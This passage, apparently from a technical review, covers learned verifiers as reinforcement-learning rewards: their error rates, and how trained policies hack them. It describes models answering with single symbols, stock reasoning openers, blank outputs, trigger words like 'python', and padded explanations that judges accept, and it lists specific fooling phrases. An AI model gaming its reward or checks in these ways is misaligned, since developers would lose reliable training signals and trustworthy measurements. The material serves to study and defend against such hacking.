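Two teams tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B on the same hard set. Yan and colleagues report 72.6% for GPT-4o and 71.8% for Qwen3-32B, while Feng and colleagues report 84.6% and 85.2%. Differences in prompts, settings or model versions must account for these gaps, which are larger than most of the differences between verifiers in the table.

When Liu and colleagues changed only the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's score on the hard set fell from 78.5% with their own prompt to about 63% with Yan and colleagues' prompt. The score of CompassVerifier-7B, which was trained on many rewritten prompts, fell by less than two points.

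The xVerify models could not follow Yan and colleagues' prompt at all. Three teams that ran xVerify-8B on the hard set with its own prompt got nearly identical accuracies of 83.1%, 83.2% and 83.3%. So a fine-tuned verifier should run with the prompt it was trained on, and a prompt for a general model needs testing on labelled examples before anyone relies on it.

### How often learned verifiers accept wrong answers

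A verifier that backs up a set of rules sees only what the rules have rejected, which is a harder mix than ordinary responses. Huang and colleagues tested this case with the mathematics responses that Math-Verify had rejected. About 17% of them were in fact correct. Several of the verifiers they tested also appear in Li and colleagues' study of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology questions. The table compares the results for three of them:

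| Verifier | Precision, rejected answers | Recall, rejected answers | Wrong answers accepted | Recall, science and mathematics | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 0.90 | 0.86 | about 2% | 93% | about 33% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | about 2% | 85% | about 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompted | 0.79 | 0.59 | about 3% | 89% | about 33% |

The first three columns are for Huang and colleagues' test and the last two are for Li and colleagues', in which the verifiers received whole responses and had room to reason. Neither team published false-positive rates, but they can be calculated from the other numbers. For example, of 1,000 rejected answers, about 170 are correct, and general-verifier accepts 86% of those, or 146. Its precision of 0.90 means that it also accepts about 16 of the 830 wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 2%.

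The calculation for Li and colleagues' test starts from general-verifier's overall accuracy of 79.0% and the 45% of responses that they report as correct. That share is somewhat uncertain, because every biology percentage they give fits a total of 249 questions instead of the stated 1,000 or so. Working back from the percentages to the counts gives 36% instead of 33%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

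General-verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers in one study and a third in another, probably because the wrong answers differed in kind. In competition mathematics, a wrong answer is often a different number. Li and colleagues chose university-level and olympiad questions with technical answers, and a strong reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the responses, so more of the wrong ones may have been near misses. They also gave every verifier xVerify's prompt, which may have put general-verifier at a disadvantage. Neither study separates these possible causes.

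Precision also depends on the share of answers that are correct. In Huang and colleagues' test, that share ranged from 24% of the rejected answers on MATH to 7% on DeepscaleR. If only 5% of the answers were correct and the two error rates stayed the same, general-verifier's precision would fall from 0.90 to 0.69.

xVerify-3B has a low false-positive rate, but it also rejects many correct answers in mathematics. In Li and colleagues' test, its recall was 96% in chemistry but only 57% in mathematics, where General-verifier's was 88%. Someone who replaced a rule-based verifier with xVerify-3B to stop losing correct answers could lose more of them on similar mathematical questions.

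For a training run, a developer would do best to label a few hundred of their own policy's responses to their own questions and calculate both error rates from those labels. Even then, the rates are measured on responses the policy wrote before training could reward it for fooling the verifier.

### Judging benchmarks

A learned judge is easier to justify for scoring a benchmark than for training. During scoring, the model gets no reward when the judge accepts a wrong answer, so it can't learn to exploit the judge's errors. A model that had already learned to fool a similar judge could still fool this one. Scoring also requires far fewer verdicts than training, so people can read the doubtful ones.

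MathArena, a platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, tests language models on mathematics. One of its benchmarks, ArXivMath, takes questions with a single final answer from recent research papers. A SymPy-based parser checked the answers until August 2026, when MathArena replaced it with a language model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that the parser became brittle as the problems got harder, and people had to step in more and more often.

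They then ran the new judge on all the earlier editions, and it agreed with the established label for 99.65% of the responses. An error rate that low hardly affects the ranking. In the October edition, for example, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4%, Gemini 4 Argon 83.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 79.8%.

The earlier editions may have been easier to judge, since the parser had handled them with some help, and the back-test leaves out the harder answers that prompted the change. Still, 99.65% is far higher than any figure in the tables above, partly because it covers all responses and not just contested ones, and partly because models have improved. Most of the verifiers in this section date from 2025, and Dekoninck and colleagues write that language models have since become able to compare answers almost perfectly.

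At this level, human labels are also an imperfect standard. Dekoninck and colleagues compared another of their judges, which classifies how models respond to false mathematical claims, with a person's labels for 100 responses. The judge and the person disagreed on five, and the person was wrong on three of those.

### What a learned judge costs

Chen and colleagues paid OpenAI $13.09 to have GPT-4o judge their test set of 6,122 items, or about $2.14 per thousand verdicts. Asking it to reason first raised the cost to $20.15 and improved accuracy by about half a point. On their second test set, reasoning slightly lowered accuracy.

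That is cheap for a benchmark with a few dozen or a few hundred questions. In training, a batch of 128 questions with eight rollouts each needs 1,024 verdicts. At the same price, these would cost about $2.20 per step, or $2,200 for 1,000 steps. Developers can avoid the fee by running a small open verifier on their own hardware, but this leaves less computing time for the policy.

Verification time depends mostly on how much the verifier writes. In Feng and colleagues' tests, discriminative verifiers wrote one token per verdict, CoSineVerifier with tools about 95, and a prompted Qwen3-4B nearly 1,160. Huang and colleagues added a 1.5B reasoning model to re-check only the answers that the rules had rejected, and training took 25.7% longer.

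Scores from a model-based verifier can be harder to reproduce than scores from a rule-based one. Apart from timeouts, the same version of a rule-based verifier always gives the same verdict on the same response. A language model that samples its output may not, and a company can change or withdraw a model it hosts. To reproduce a score, others need the judge's exact version, prompt and sampling settings. An open model is safer than a hosted one because they can keep its weights. Publishing the responses, as MathArena does, also helps because anyone who doubts the judge can rescore them with another.

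## How a model in training learns to fool a learned verifier

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to judge answers, and its accuracy on a fixed test set improved. When they used this verifier's judgments as the reward, the model being trained learned to answer mathematics questions with single symbols and meaningless text, because the verifier accepted them.

### A run that diverged after 450 iterations

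The verifier was the 1.5B model that Huang and colleagues had made by rejection fine-tuning. They started from a DeepSeek reasoning model and trained it on about 20,000 of its own judgments of DeepscaleR answers that agreed with GPT-4o's. After this training, the model's recall on answers that Math-Verify had rejected rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73.

They placed this verifier behind Math-Verify, so a response earned the reward if either accepted it. They trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on DeepscaleR, in batches of 1,024 questions with eight rollouts each. For an oracle reward, they had GPT-4o judge new responses to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint.

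The training reward and the oracle reward stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped while the oracle reward fell, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. In most of the exploits, the policy either answered with a single symbol or wrote a long, meaningless text. The rule-based verifier, Math-Verify, didn't prevent this because the responses it rejected were passed on to the fine-tuned model.

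Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Skywork-OR1 and on a general-science dataset. The first two columns of the results table are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, taken at each run's best checkpoint, and the last is the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Verifier used in training | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
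| None (model before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then the untuned 1.5B model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned 1.5B model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

On DeepscaleR, the hacked run looks harmless because the table reports its best checkpoint, which scored slightly above the run with rules alone. The last checkpoint was far worse. On Skywork-OR1, the two rewards diverged at step 400, and even the best checkpoint scored 3.2 points below the run with rules alone. On general science, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy ended up no better than before training.

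The untuned model served as a control. Its training reward stayed close to the oracle reward, and the policy trained with it had the best average on DeepscaleR. This suggests fine-tuning made the verifier easier to exploit, but the evidence is not strong. In the tests on fixed data, the untuned model's prompt left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, while the fine-tuned model's prompt included the question. If the training runs used the same prompts, fine-tuning was not the only difference. Huang and colleagues also report no hacking in the runs with General-verifier, another fine-tuned generative verifier.

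Huang and colleagues found that the untuned verifier also accepted meaningless answers when they tested it directly. They suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit this. If so, the same verifier might fail with a stronger policy.

A run with the discriminative verifier xVerify-3B showed no sign of hacking either. Its training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward, and the policy scored 21.7% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with 17.8% for the best checkpoint of the hacked run.

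### A much larger judge

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar collapse with a judge almost 50 times larger, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used without fine-tuning. It judged ordinary responses well, scoring 94.3% on Yan and colleagues' standard test set and agreeing closely with human labels on 500 responses (Cohen's kappa of 0.88).

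The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only reasoning openers, stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. The judge consistently accepted them. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs ended up as the same phrase.

Gupta and Joshi also summarise a training experiment by Yan and colleagues, in which judges that were at least 92% accurate improved the policy and judges that were at most 81% accurate left it worse than before training. Zhao and colleagues' judge was in the higher of these accuracy ranges, so high accuracy on ordinary responses does not rule out a collapse.

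Two warning signs in this run could be detected without a second judge. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence, which in this kind of training usually measures the distance from the starting model, rose sharply. A developer can log both with almost no effort. But a check on length alone would have missed the long meaningless texts in Huang and colleagues' run.

Whether a policy finds an exploit depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi report that in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), 5 of 10 training runs on MATH with different random seeds collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, which the policy settled on within about 170 steps. A developer who trained only once with such a judge would have an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. The clean runs in Huang and colleagues' table are therefore only limited evidence that those verifiers are safe.

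### From one accepted response to all of them

GRPO trains the policy to repeat responses that the verifier accepts by a rare mistake. Suppose a question is too hard for the policy and all eight rollouts are wrong, but one of them stops after an opening phrase and the verifier accepts it. That rollout has an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38. The update makes the phrase more likely on other questions too, because the phrase can open a response to any question, whereas a correct answer to this question would be of no use elsewhere.

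Next time, perhaps four of the eight rollouts consist of the phrase. Each of those has an advantage of +1, and each real attempt with a wrong answer has −1. Once seven rollouts consist of the phrase, a remaining wrong attempt has −2.65, so the update pushes hard against trying to solve the problem. If the remaining attempt is correct, the verifier accepts all eight and there is no update. When all eight rollouts consist of the phrase, every advantage is also zero, so the reward does not push the policy back.

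The first step requires only one mistake by the verifier, and there are many chances for one during training. If each of Huang and colleagues' iterations used a full batch, the policy had written about 3.7 million responses by iteration 450, compared with 8,000 in their fixed test set. A kind of response that the policy produces once in 100,000 attempts would probably be absent from the test set but appear about 37 times in training.

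A trigger doesn't have to work every time. Let $a$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response with the trigger, and $p$ the probability that it accepts an ordinary response to the same question. If a share $h$ of the responses contains the trigger, the mean reward is $ha+(1-h)p$, and the expected reward of a triggered response exceeds this mean by

$$(1-h)(a-p).$$

The trigger therefore spreads on questions where the verifier accepts it more often than an ordinary attempt. On hard questions, where $p$ is close to zero, even an unreliable trigger can meet this condition. On questions that the policy nearly always solves, a trigger can barely raise the acceptance rate.

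Ordinary learning raises $p$, so it competes with the trigger. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with decimal sums, a verifier that accepted every response containing a certain word made the policy collapse. When the verifier accepted such responses only 80% of the time, Qwen3-1.7B began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the error, and training was almost normal. This fits the formula, since a policy that can learn to solve more than 80% of the sums eventually earns more reward by solving them than by using the word.

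### Plateau and collapse

Those experiments also show how much the kind of false acceptance matters. Egashira and colleagues altered a perfect verifier so that it accepted certain wrong answers, then measured the trained model's accuracy on new sums.

| Wrong answers accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| 20%, at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| 50%, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
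| All within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| All within 100% of the right answer | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| All in responses containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| All in responses containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, Qwen solved 20.6% of the sums and OLMo 16.2%. When the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, Qwen scored only 3.4 points lower than with clean training. The drop was 21 points when the verifier accepted wrong answers whenever the response contained "Certainly", and when the trigger word was "python", the model ended up much worse than before training.

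The two words had such different effects because the policy learned to write different things with them. It put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise sensible calculation. Once every response contained the word, they all earned the reward, so the policy stopped improving. It could still do the sums. Given 16 attempts at each question, Qwen answered 90.0% of the questions correctly at least once, close to the 91.0% after clean training.

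With "python", the policy learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by a made-up output. No program ran, so the number was usually wrong. The update rewarded this instead of step-by-step arithmetic, and Qwen solved only 4.0% of the questions even with 16 attempts.

The false-positive rate at the start of training did not reveal the problem, because few early responses contained the word. The initial rate also failed to predict the outcome when Egashira and colleagues compared two tolerances. One verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one. The other accepted half of that interval, so it allowed errors in one direction only. The second verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start, yet training went worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that the policy learned from the one-sided interval to overestimate or underestimate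 systematically.

Whether a verifier's error affects training also depends on what the policy tends to write. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier's error had no effect on it. Testing a verifier with one policy therefore doesn't establish how the verifier will behave with another.

### Which triggers take over

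To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues introduced a quantity called conditional advantage. It measures whether responses that contain a trigger are better or worse than the rest of their group, according to the perfect verifier. If $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ would have with correct verdicts, the conditional advantage is

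$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

In a group of four rollouts with one correct, the correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct rollout and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +0.58, the average of those two rollouts' advantages. If it appears only in wrong rollouts, it is −0.58.

Egashira and colleagues then sampled 9,216 responses from OLMo3-7B before training and looked for three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They picked 29 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and 22 with a negative one. For each of the 51 phrases, they trained a separate model with a verifier that accepted every response containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

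| Trigger phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare, because the policy learned them along with correct reasoning. A rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage died out because most correct answers came without it, but a common trigger of this kind took over before it could die out. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

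Gupta and Joshi say that the drop in accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and starting frequency. The four runs don't fit this rule. "Let me verify" has a negative product and the best outcome, while "reason step by" has a more negative product and the worst outcome. Gupta and Joshi also say that the policy ignored the trigger that worked half the time because its conditional advantage was too low. But conditional advantage depends only on correct verdicts, so the verifier's error rate doesn't affect it.

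The experiment has a practical limit, because someone has to know the trigger before they can calculate its conditional advantage. The rarest phrases in the experiment occurred in about 5% of responses. Single symbols and bare opening phrases are presumably much rarer in a normal model's answers to mathematics questions, and they never contain a correct solution. Going by the pattern in the table, they should have died out. They probably survived because the training questions were hard, and when hardly any rollouts are correct, little pushes the trigger's frequency down.

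Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a theoretical condition for the growth of such exploits. They divide responses into correct ones ($G$), wrong ones that the verifier accepts ($H$, for hacks) and rejected ones ($N$), and assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. For each group, let $\bar s$ be the change to the model's parameters that raises the group's log-probability fastest. The share $q$ grows when

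$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

The product on the left is positive when learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to correct responses, and negative when it makes them less likely. The term with $q$ is never negative and grows as hacks become more common, so hacking can reinforce itself.

This may explain the four phrases. If a trigger occurs with correct reasoning, the product is likely to be positive and the hacks spread even if they start out rare. If it occurs with bad reasoning, the product is negative, and the hacks spread only if $q$ is large enough to outweigh it. The match is only approximate, because Egashira and colleagues count all responses with the trigger, both correct and wrong.

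In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, the course of training depended on the starting value of $q$. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout, although the reward kept rising.

### Hand-written rules can be gamed too

Rule-based verifiers have this problem too. Egashira and colleagues found it in experiments that used only such verifiers. No one would write a rule that accepts every response with a certain word, but developers do write rules that accept numerical answers within a tolerance. With a tolerance of 10% or 100%, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, because the policy learned to give answers that were close enough and got no extra reward for exact ones.

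Those tolerances are far looser than the ones in real verifiers, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had trouble with much tighter ones. It collapsed at every tolerance that Egashira and colleagues tried except 0.0001, the relative tolerance in the Qwen-Math grader, where it still reached a plateau. Sums of long decimals are an unfavourable case because a small slip leaves the answer nearly right. A dataset with small whole-number answers would not have this problem.

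Rules can also fail when they check a stand-in for the real goal. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles that ask for a general rule explaining a set of labelled examples. The verifier checked only whether a response gave each example its correct label. Moya and colleagues report that the trained models often listed the labels one by one instead of giving a general rule. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The training reward and the true reward began to diverge at about step 250. A stricter verifier that tested the structure of the answer kept the gap between them near zero.

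Moya and colleagues built a simpler case, in which a model had to replace the digits in a sequence and a rule-based verifier compared only the last two digits with the right answer. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were hacks, so the experiment shows how fast GRPO can amplify an exploit that the model has already learned.

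Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared hand-written rules with a language-model judge in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. The task was to explain why a program had allowed or blocked a request by naming which of ten features of the request determined the decision. They knew the program fully, so they could calculate exactly how good each explanation was.

One rule rewarded an explanation if the features it named were enough to determine the decision. An explanation that names nearly all the features will always pass. The policy learned to name more features, going from about six to 7.5 in one run and from about five to 8.6 in another. In the first run, the reward under the rule reached 0.940 on new cases, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Policies trained on the exact score reached 0.871 on average. Another rule, which rewarded right features without penalising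 wrong ones, led to the same padding.

When a Claude Haiku model judged which features an explanation had named, the policy reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact score. The policies here gamed the rules but not the judge. However, the judge was tested in one run of 150 steps, shorter than any of Huang and colleagues' runs before they diverged, and identifying named features is easier than comparing long formulas.

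Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. The judge did so 9% of the time in a test after training, and the rule that ignored padding did so 21% of the time on a similar set. They also found that, for the same amount of misranking, verifiers that overrate explanations did more damage than verifiers that underrate them. They estimated 2.3 times as much damage in the original experiments and 3.2 times as much in a replication, with wide margins of error in both.

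Whether a policy can exploit a verifier depends on what the verifier checks and what the policy can write. A rule that compares the complete final answer with the reference leaves the policy little to exploit, which is the advantage of rules in mathematics. That advantage shrinks with every fallback that guesses where the answer is and every normalisation step that makes different answers identical.

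### Why the training log can't settle the matter

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't detect hacking from the verifier's verdicts alone. The same verifier could be used in two cases, one in which every accepted response is correct and one in which some are wrong. It would return the same verdicts in both, so the policy would receive the same updates and write the same responses with the same probabilities. A program that reads only the records of the run would therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases, even with more data from the same verifier.

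The theorem does not account for other knowledge about what counts as correct. A person who reads the responses knows that a single symbol does not solve a geometry problem, and a sudden drop in response length is a good reason to read them. Errors such as the near misses accepted under a loose tolerance are harder to notice because the responses look normal.

The developer needs some of the accepted responses checked by a second source. In the digit experiment, Moya and colleagues used correct labels to adjust the updates, and the share of correct responses reached 97.2% when they labelled every accepted response and 95.2% when they labelled a quarter of them. Huang and colleagues used their second judge only to monitor the run. At the price xVerify's makers paid for GPT-4o's verdicts, judging 1,000 responses from each checkpoint costs about $2 per checkpoint.

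The second judge can be wrong too. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes accepts the same kinds of empty response that ruined their run. In Huang and colleagues' run, GPT-4o rejected enough meaningless answers to expose the divergence, but if it accepted others, the policy's real accuracy fell further than the oracle reward did.

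## Testing and hardening a learned verifier

A developer can find many of a learned verifier's weaknesses before using it to train a policy. The tests take a few hundred labels and some thousands of verdicts, which is little effort compared with what a ruined training run wastes. Some checking has to continue during training, because the policy may write things that no tester thought of.

### Both error rates, on the policy's own responses

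This test should use responses from the policy that the verifier will train, and questions from that policy's training set. If the questions are hard, a random sample will contain few accepted responses, and so few chances to see a false acceptance, so it is better to sample accepted and rejected responses separately.

Suppose a developer's verifier accepts 1,000 of 10,000 responses. A person labels 300 of the accepted responses and finds 15 wrong, then labels 300 of the rejected ones and finds 6 correct. At those rates, the verifier accepted 50 wrong answers and rejected 180 correct ones. That makes 8,870 wrong answers and 1,130 correct ones in all, so the false-positive rate is about 0.6% and the false-negative rate about 16%. The false-negative estimate is imprecise because it rests on only six mistakes. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 7% to 29%, so the developer should label more of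 the rejected responses.

These rates can go out of date as the policy changes, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them at both the start and the end of training. They cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Having a reference answer should reduce this drift, and Gupta and Joshi only hypothesize that it occurs in verifiers that have one.

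### Responses that contain no answer

The next test gives the verifier a real question, its reference answer and a response that can't be right, such as a blank space or the word "Solution". Nobody has to label the responses, because every acceptance is an error.

Huang and colleagues paired 471 DeepscaleR questions with 13 kinds of worthless response, giving 6,123 probes per verifier. Some responses, such as a lone bracket or 1,000 random characters, resembled what their policy wrote in the hacked run. Others stated that the answer was correct, imitated a system message or contained a ready-made verdict. Zhao and colleagues tried ten short responses on 18,252 questions from five benchmarks. Four were blank or a punctuation mark, and six were reasoning openers, three of them in languages other than English.

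The table shows the share of probes that each judge accepted. The "worst" columns give this share for the most successful of the 13 patterns and for the most successful short response on any one benchmark.

| Judge | 13 patterns, average | 13 patterns, worst | Ten short responses, average | Ten short responses, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.7% | 77.9% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7% | 11.5% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
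| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 10.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | – | – | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | – | – | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | – | – | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Untuned 1.5B reasoning model | 12.3% | 25.5% | – | – |
| The same model, fine-tuned (hacked in training) | 18.8% | 35.0% | – | – |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 7.7% | 28.5% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Omni-Judge | – | – | 14.3% | 54.1% |
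| xVerify-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.4% | – | – |
| xVerify-3B | 0.4% | 1.1% | – | – |

These judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about judges from late 2026, but the test is just as useful for a new model.

Larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Among the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models in Huang and colleagues' probes, the average acceptance rate fell from 6.2% at 1.5B to 1.2% at 72B. But the 32B model accepted 16.6% of responses that contained a claim of correctness and a vague reason, while the 14B and 72B models accepted none. The 72B model specialised for mathematics had an average acceptance rate of 12.0%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the 7B and 14B models were the hardest to fool among the sizes that judged ordinary responses well, and the 32B and 72B models were easier to fool.

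The two studies report very different rates for Qwen2.5-72B, 1.2% and 66.8%. The prompt is a likely reason. Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt includes the question. When they removed the question, the model's average fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic. Huang and colleagues' usual prompt for untuned models leaves the question out, and if they used it for the probes too, that would explain much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model given the question solves it, then compares the reference with its own solution instead of the response.

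Removing the question is therefore an easy defence in mathematics, but it leaves the judge without the context needed to interpret 45 as 45° and match it to π/4. It also helped Qwen2.5-72B much less on open-ended general questions, where the average fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Asking a judge to reason before giving its verdict is not a reliable defence. When Zhao and colleagues did this and took the majority of five verdicts, the average fell to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B.

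#### How many probes are enough

If a verifier accepts a certain kind of response at a rate $r$, the chance that it rejects all of $n$ independent probes is $(1-r)^n$. For $r=1\%$ and $n=300$, that is 4.9%. So if 300 probes produce no acceptances, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 probes. xVerify-0.5B accepted none of the 471 probes for each of several of Huang and colleagues' patterns, which shows only that its acceptance rates for those patterns are below about 0.6%.

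Independent probes need different questions, because a verifier that doesn't sample its output always gives the same verdict on the same input. Acceptances also need to be counted separately for each trigger, because an average over many triggers could hide one that often works. On MATH, general-verifier accepted a blank space 66.8% of the time but a full stop only 1.3% of the time. Testing ten triggers with 3,000 probes each takes 30,000 verdicts, which would cost about $64 at the rate paid for GPT-4o in the xVerify paper and very little with a small open model.

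Whether a 1% acceptance rate is low enough depends on how the acceptances are distributed across questions. If the verifier accepts a trigger 1% of the time on every question, the trigger could spread only on questions that the policy almost never solves. But the verifier may instead always accept it on one question in a hundred. Reading the accepted probes will show whether those questions have something in common, such as a very short reference answer.

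#### Looking for new triggers

Blocking known trigger phrases is a weak defence, because a verifier that resists them may still be fooled by other wordings. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones close in meaning to their English openers. GPT-4o accepted one of the results, "Let's do this step by step.", as a correct answer on half of the grade-school problems.

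A more aggressive method is to search the judge's own likely outputs for text that flips its verdict. Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu used this method in *AdvJudge-Zero* to find triggers that worked more than 90% of the time on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They describe this as an upper bound. More realistic text appended to a response worked between 27.5% and 58% of the time on judges built from Llama models, and at most 23% of the time on those built from Qwen and Gemma models.

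Probes that contain a fake verdict should use the verifier's own output format. Many of Huang and colleagues' fake verdicts read "Final Decision: Yes", but the prompts they wrote for their own verifiers ask for a boxed 1 or 0, so a boxed 1 might have worked more often.

### A permissive and a strict verifier, side by side

Empty responses don't test how a verifier handles a wrong answer that looks plausible. Software engineers test for such cases by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied fuzzing to rule-based verifiers by running a permissive version and a strict one on the same responses. Any response that only the permissive version accepts is a possible exploit.

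Ray's permissive mathematics verifier accepted a response if the first number anywhere in it was right. The test responses included contradictory answers, missing answer markers, loosely rounded numbers and correct answers in unusual forms. In each of ten runs, 120 of the 200 responses were wrong, and the permissive verifier accepted about 83% of those. Ray then added checks one at a time:

| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted |
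|---|---|
| First number in the response | 100 of 120 |
| Also requires a marked final answer | 28 of 120 |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 of 120 |
| Also compares numbers strictly | 0 of 120 |

The table shows which repairs are worth making. The contradiction check removed nothing beyond what the marker had already removed, at least on these responses. The 83% figure can't be generalized to real verifiers, because Ray planted the bugs.

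Ray also ran 100 of the responses through Math-Verify, which accepted all 40 correct ones and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those 10 contained the right value but did not mark it as the final answer, so whether accepting them is an error depends on how strict the task is. A stricter checker built on SymPy accepted all 40 correct responses and none of the 60 wrong ones. Ray presents this as a trade-off, since the stricter checker accepts a narrower range of responses and could parse only 76 of the 100, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. The stricter checker did not reject any correct responses in this test, but a set with more varied correct answers would better show whether it does.

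When testing a learned verifier, a developer can use Math-Verify as the strict verifier for comparison. The two will disagree on many correct answers that the rules reject, so a person or a stronger judge has to label the disagreements. Wrong answers close to the reference, such as an off-by-one integer, a flipped sign, or one missing solution out of three, deserve the most attention. The developer can then alter the wrong responses that the learned verifier accepted and test it again. After one such round in Ray's experiment, every new response was wrongly accepted by the permissive verifier and rejected by the strict one.

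### Why xVerify was hard to fool

Both xVerify models are discriminative, and they accepted fewer worthless responses in Huang and colleagues' probes than any of the generative verifiers did. The best generative models were close behind. Qwen2.5-72B accepted an average of 1.2% of them, and a 14B reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.6%.

Huang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but tested neither. One is that a generative verifier writes text before its verdict, and a misleading response can steer that text. The other is that training only on right-or-wrong verdicts teaches a model to ignore irrelevant features of a response, whereas a model that learns to write whole explanations may pick up on style.

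Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt allowed general-purpose judges to output only YES or NO, and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted two-thirds of the worthless responses. This is evidence against the idea that judges are fooled because they write out their reasoning, and it shows that forbidding an ordinary model to explain itself isn't enough to make it safe.

There is better evidence that training can make a verifier harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues tested Multi-sub RM, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 160,000 examples labeled YES or NO. It accepted 1.1% of the short responses on average, compared with 12.6% for the original model, although the two used different prompts. It was also much harder to fool than Qwen2.5-72B, the model that produced its training labels.

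The content of the training examples may matter too. Chen and colleagues, who made xVerify, told their human annotators to mark a response as incorrect if it never settled on a clear answer, so xVerify may have learned from labelled examples that a response without an answer is wrong. To separate these explanations, someone could fine-tune the same model twice on the same responses and labels, once with written reasoning and once without, and probe both.

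### Why accuracy doesn't settle the choice

On Chen and colleagues' test set, xVerify-3B is about 97% accurate, compared with 66% for Math-Verify. But Gupta and Joshi report that training with xVerify as the reward improved on training with Math-Verify by only 0.8 points.

On the mathematics questions alone, xVerify-3B scored 95.7% and Math-Verify 86.7%, a gap of only nine points. On mathematics from datasets that xVerify had not trained on, they scored 94.3% and 87.7%. Training narrows the gap further, because the policy trained with Math-Verify in the same study learned to box its answers, and Math-Verify makes fewer mistakes on boxed answers.

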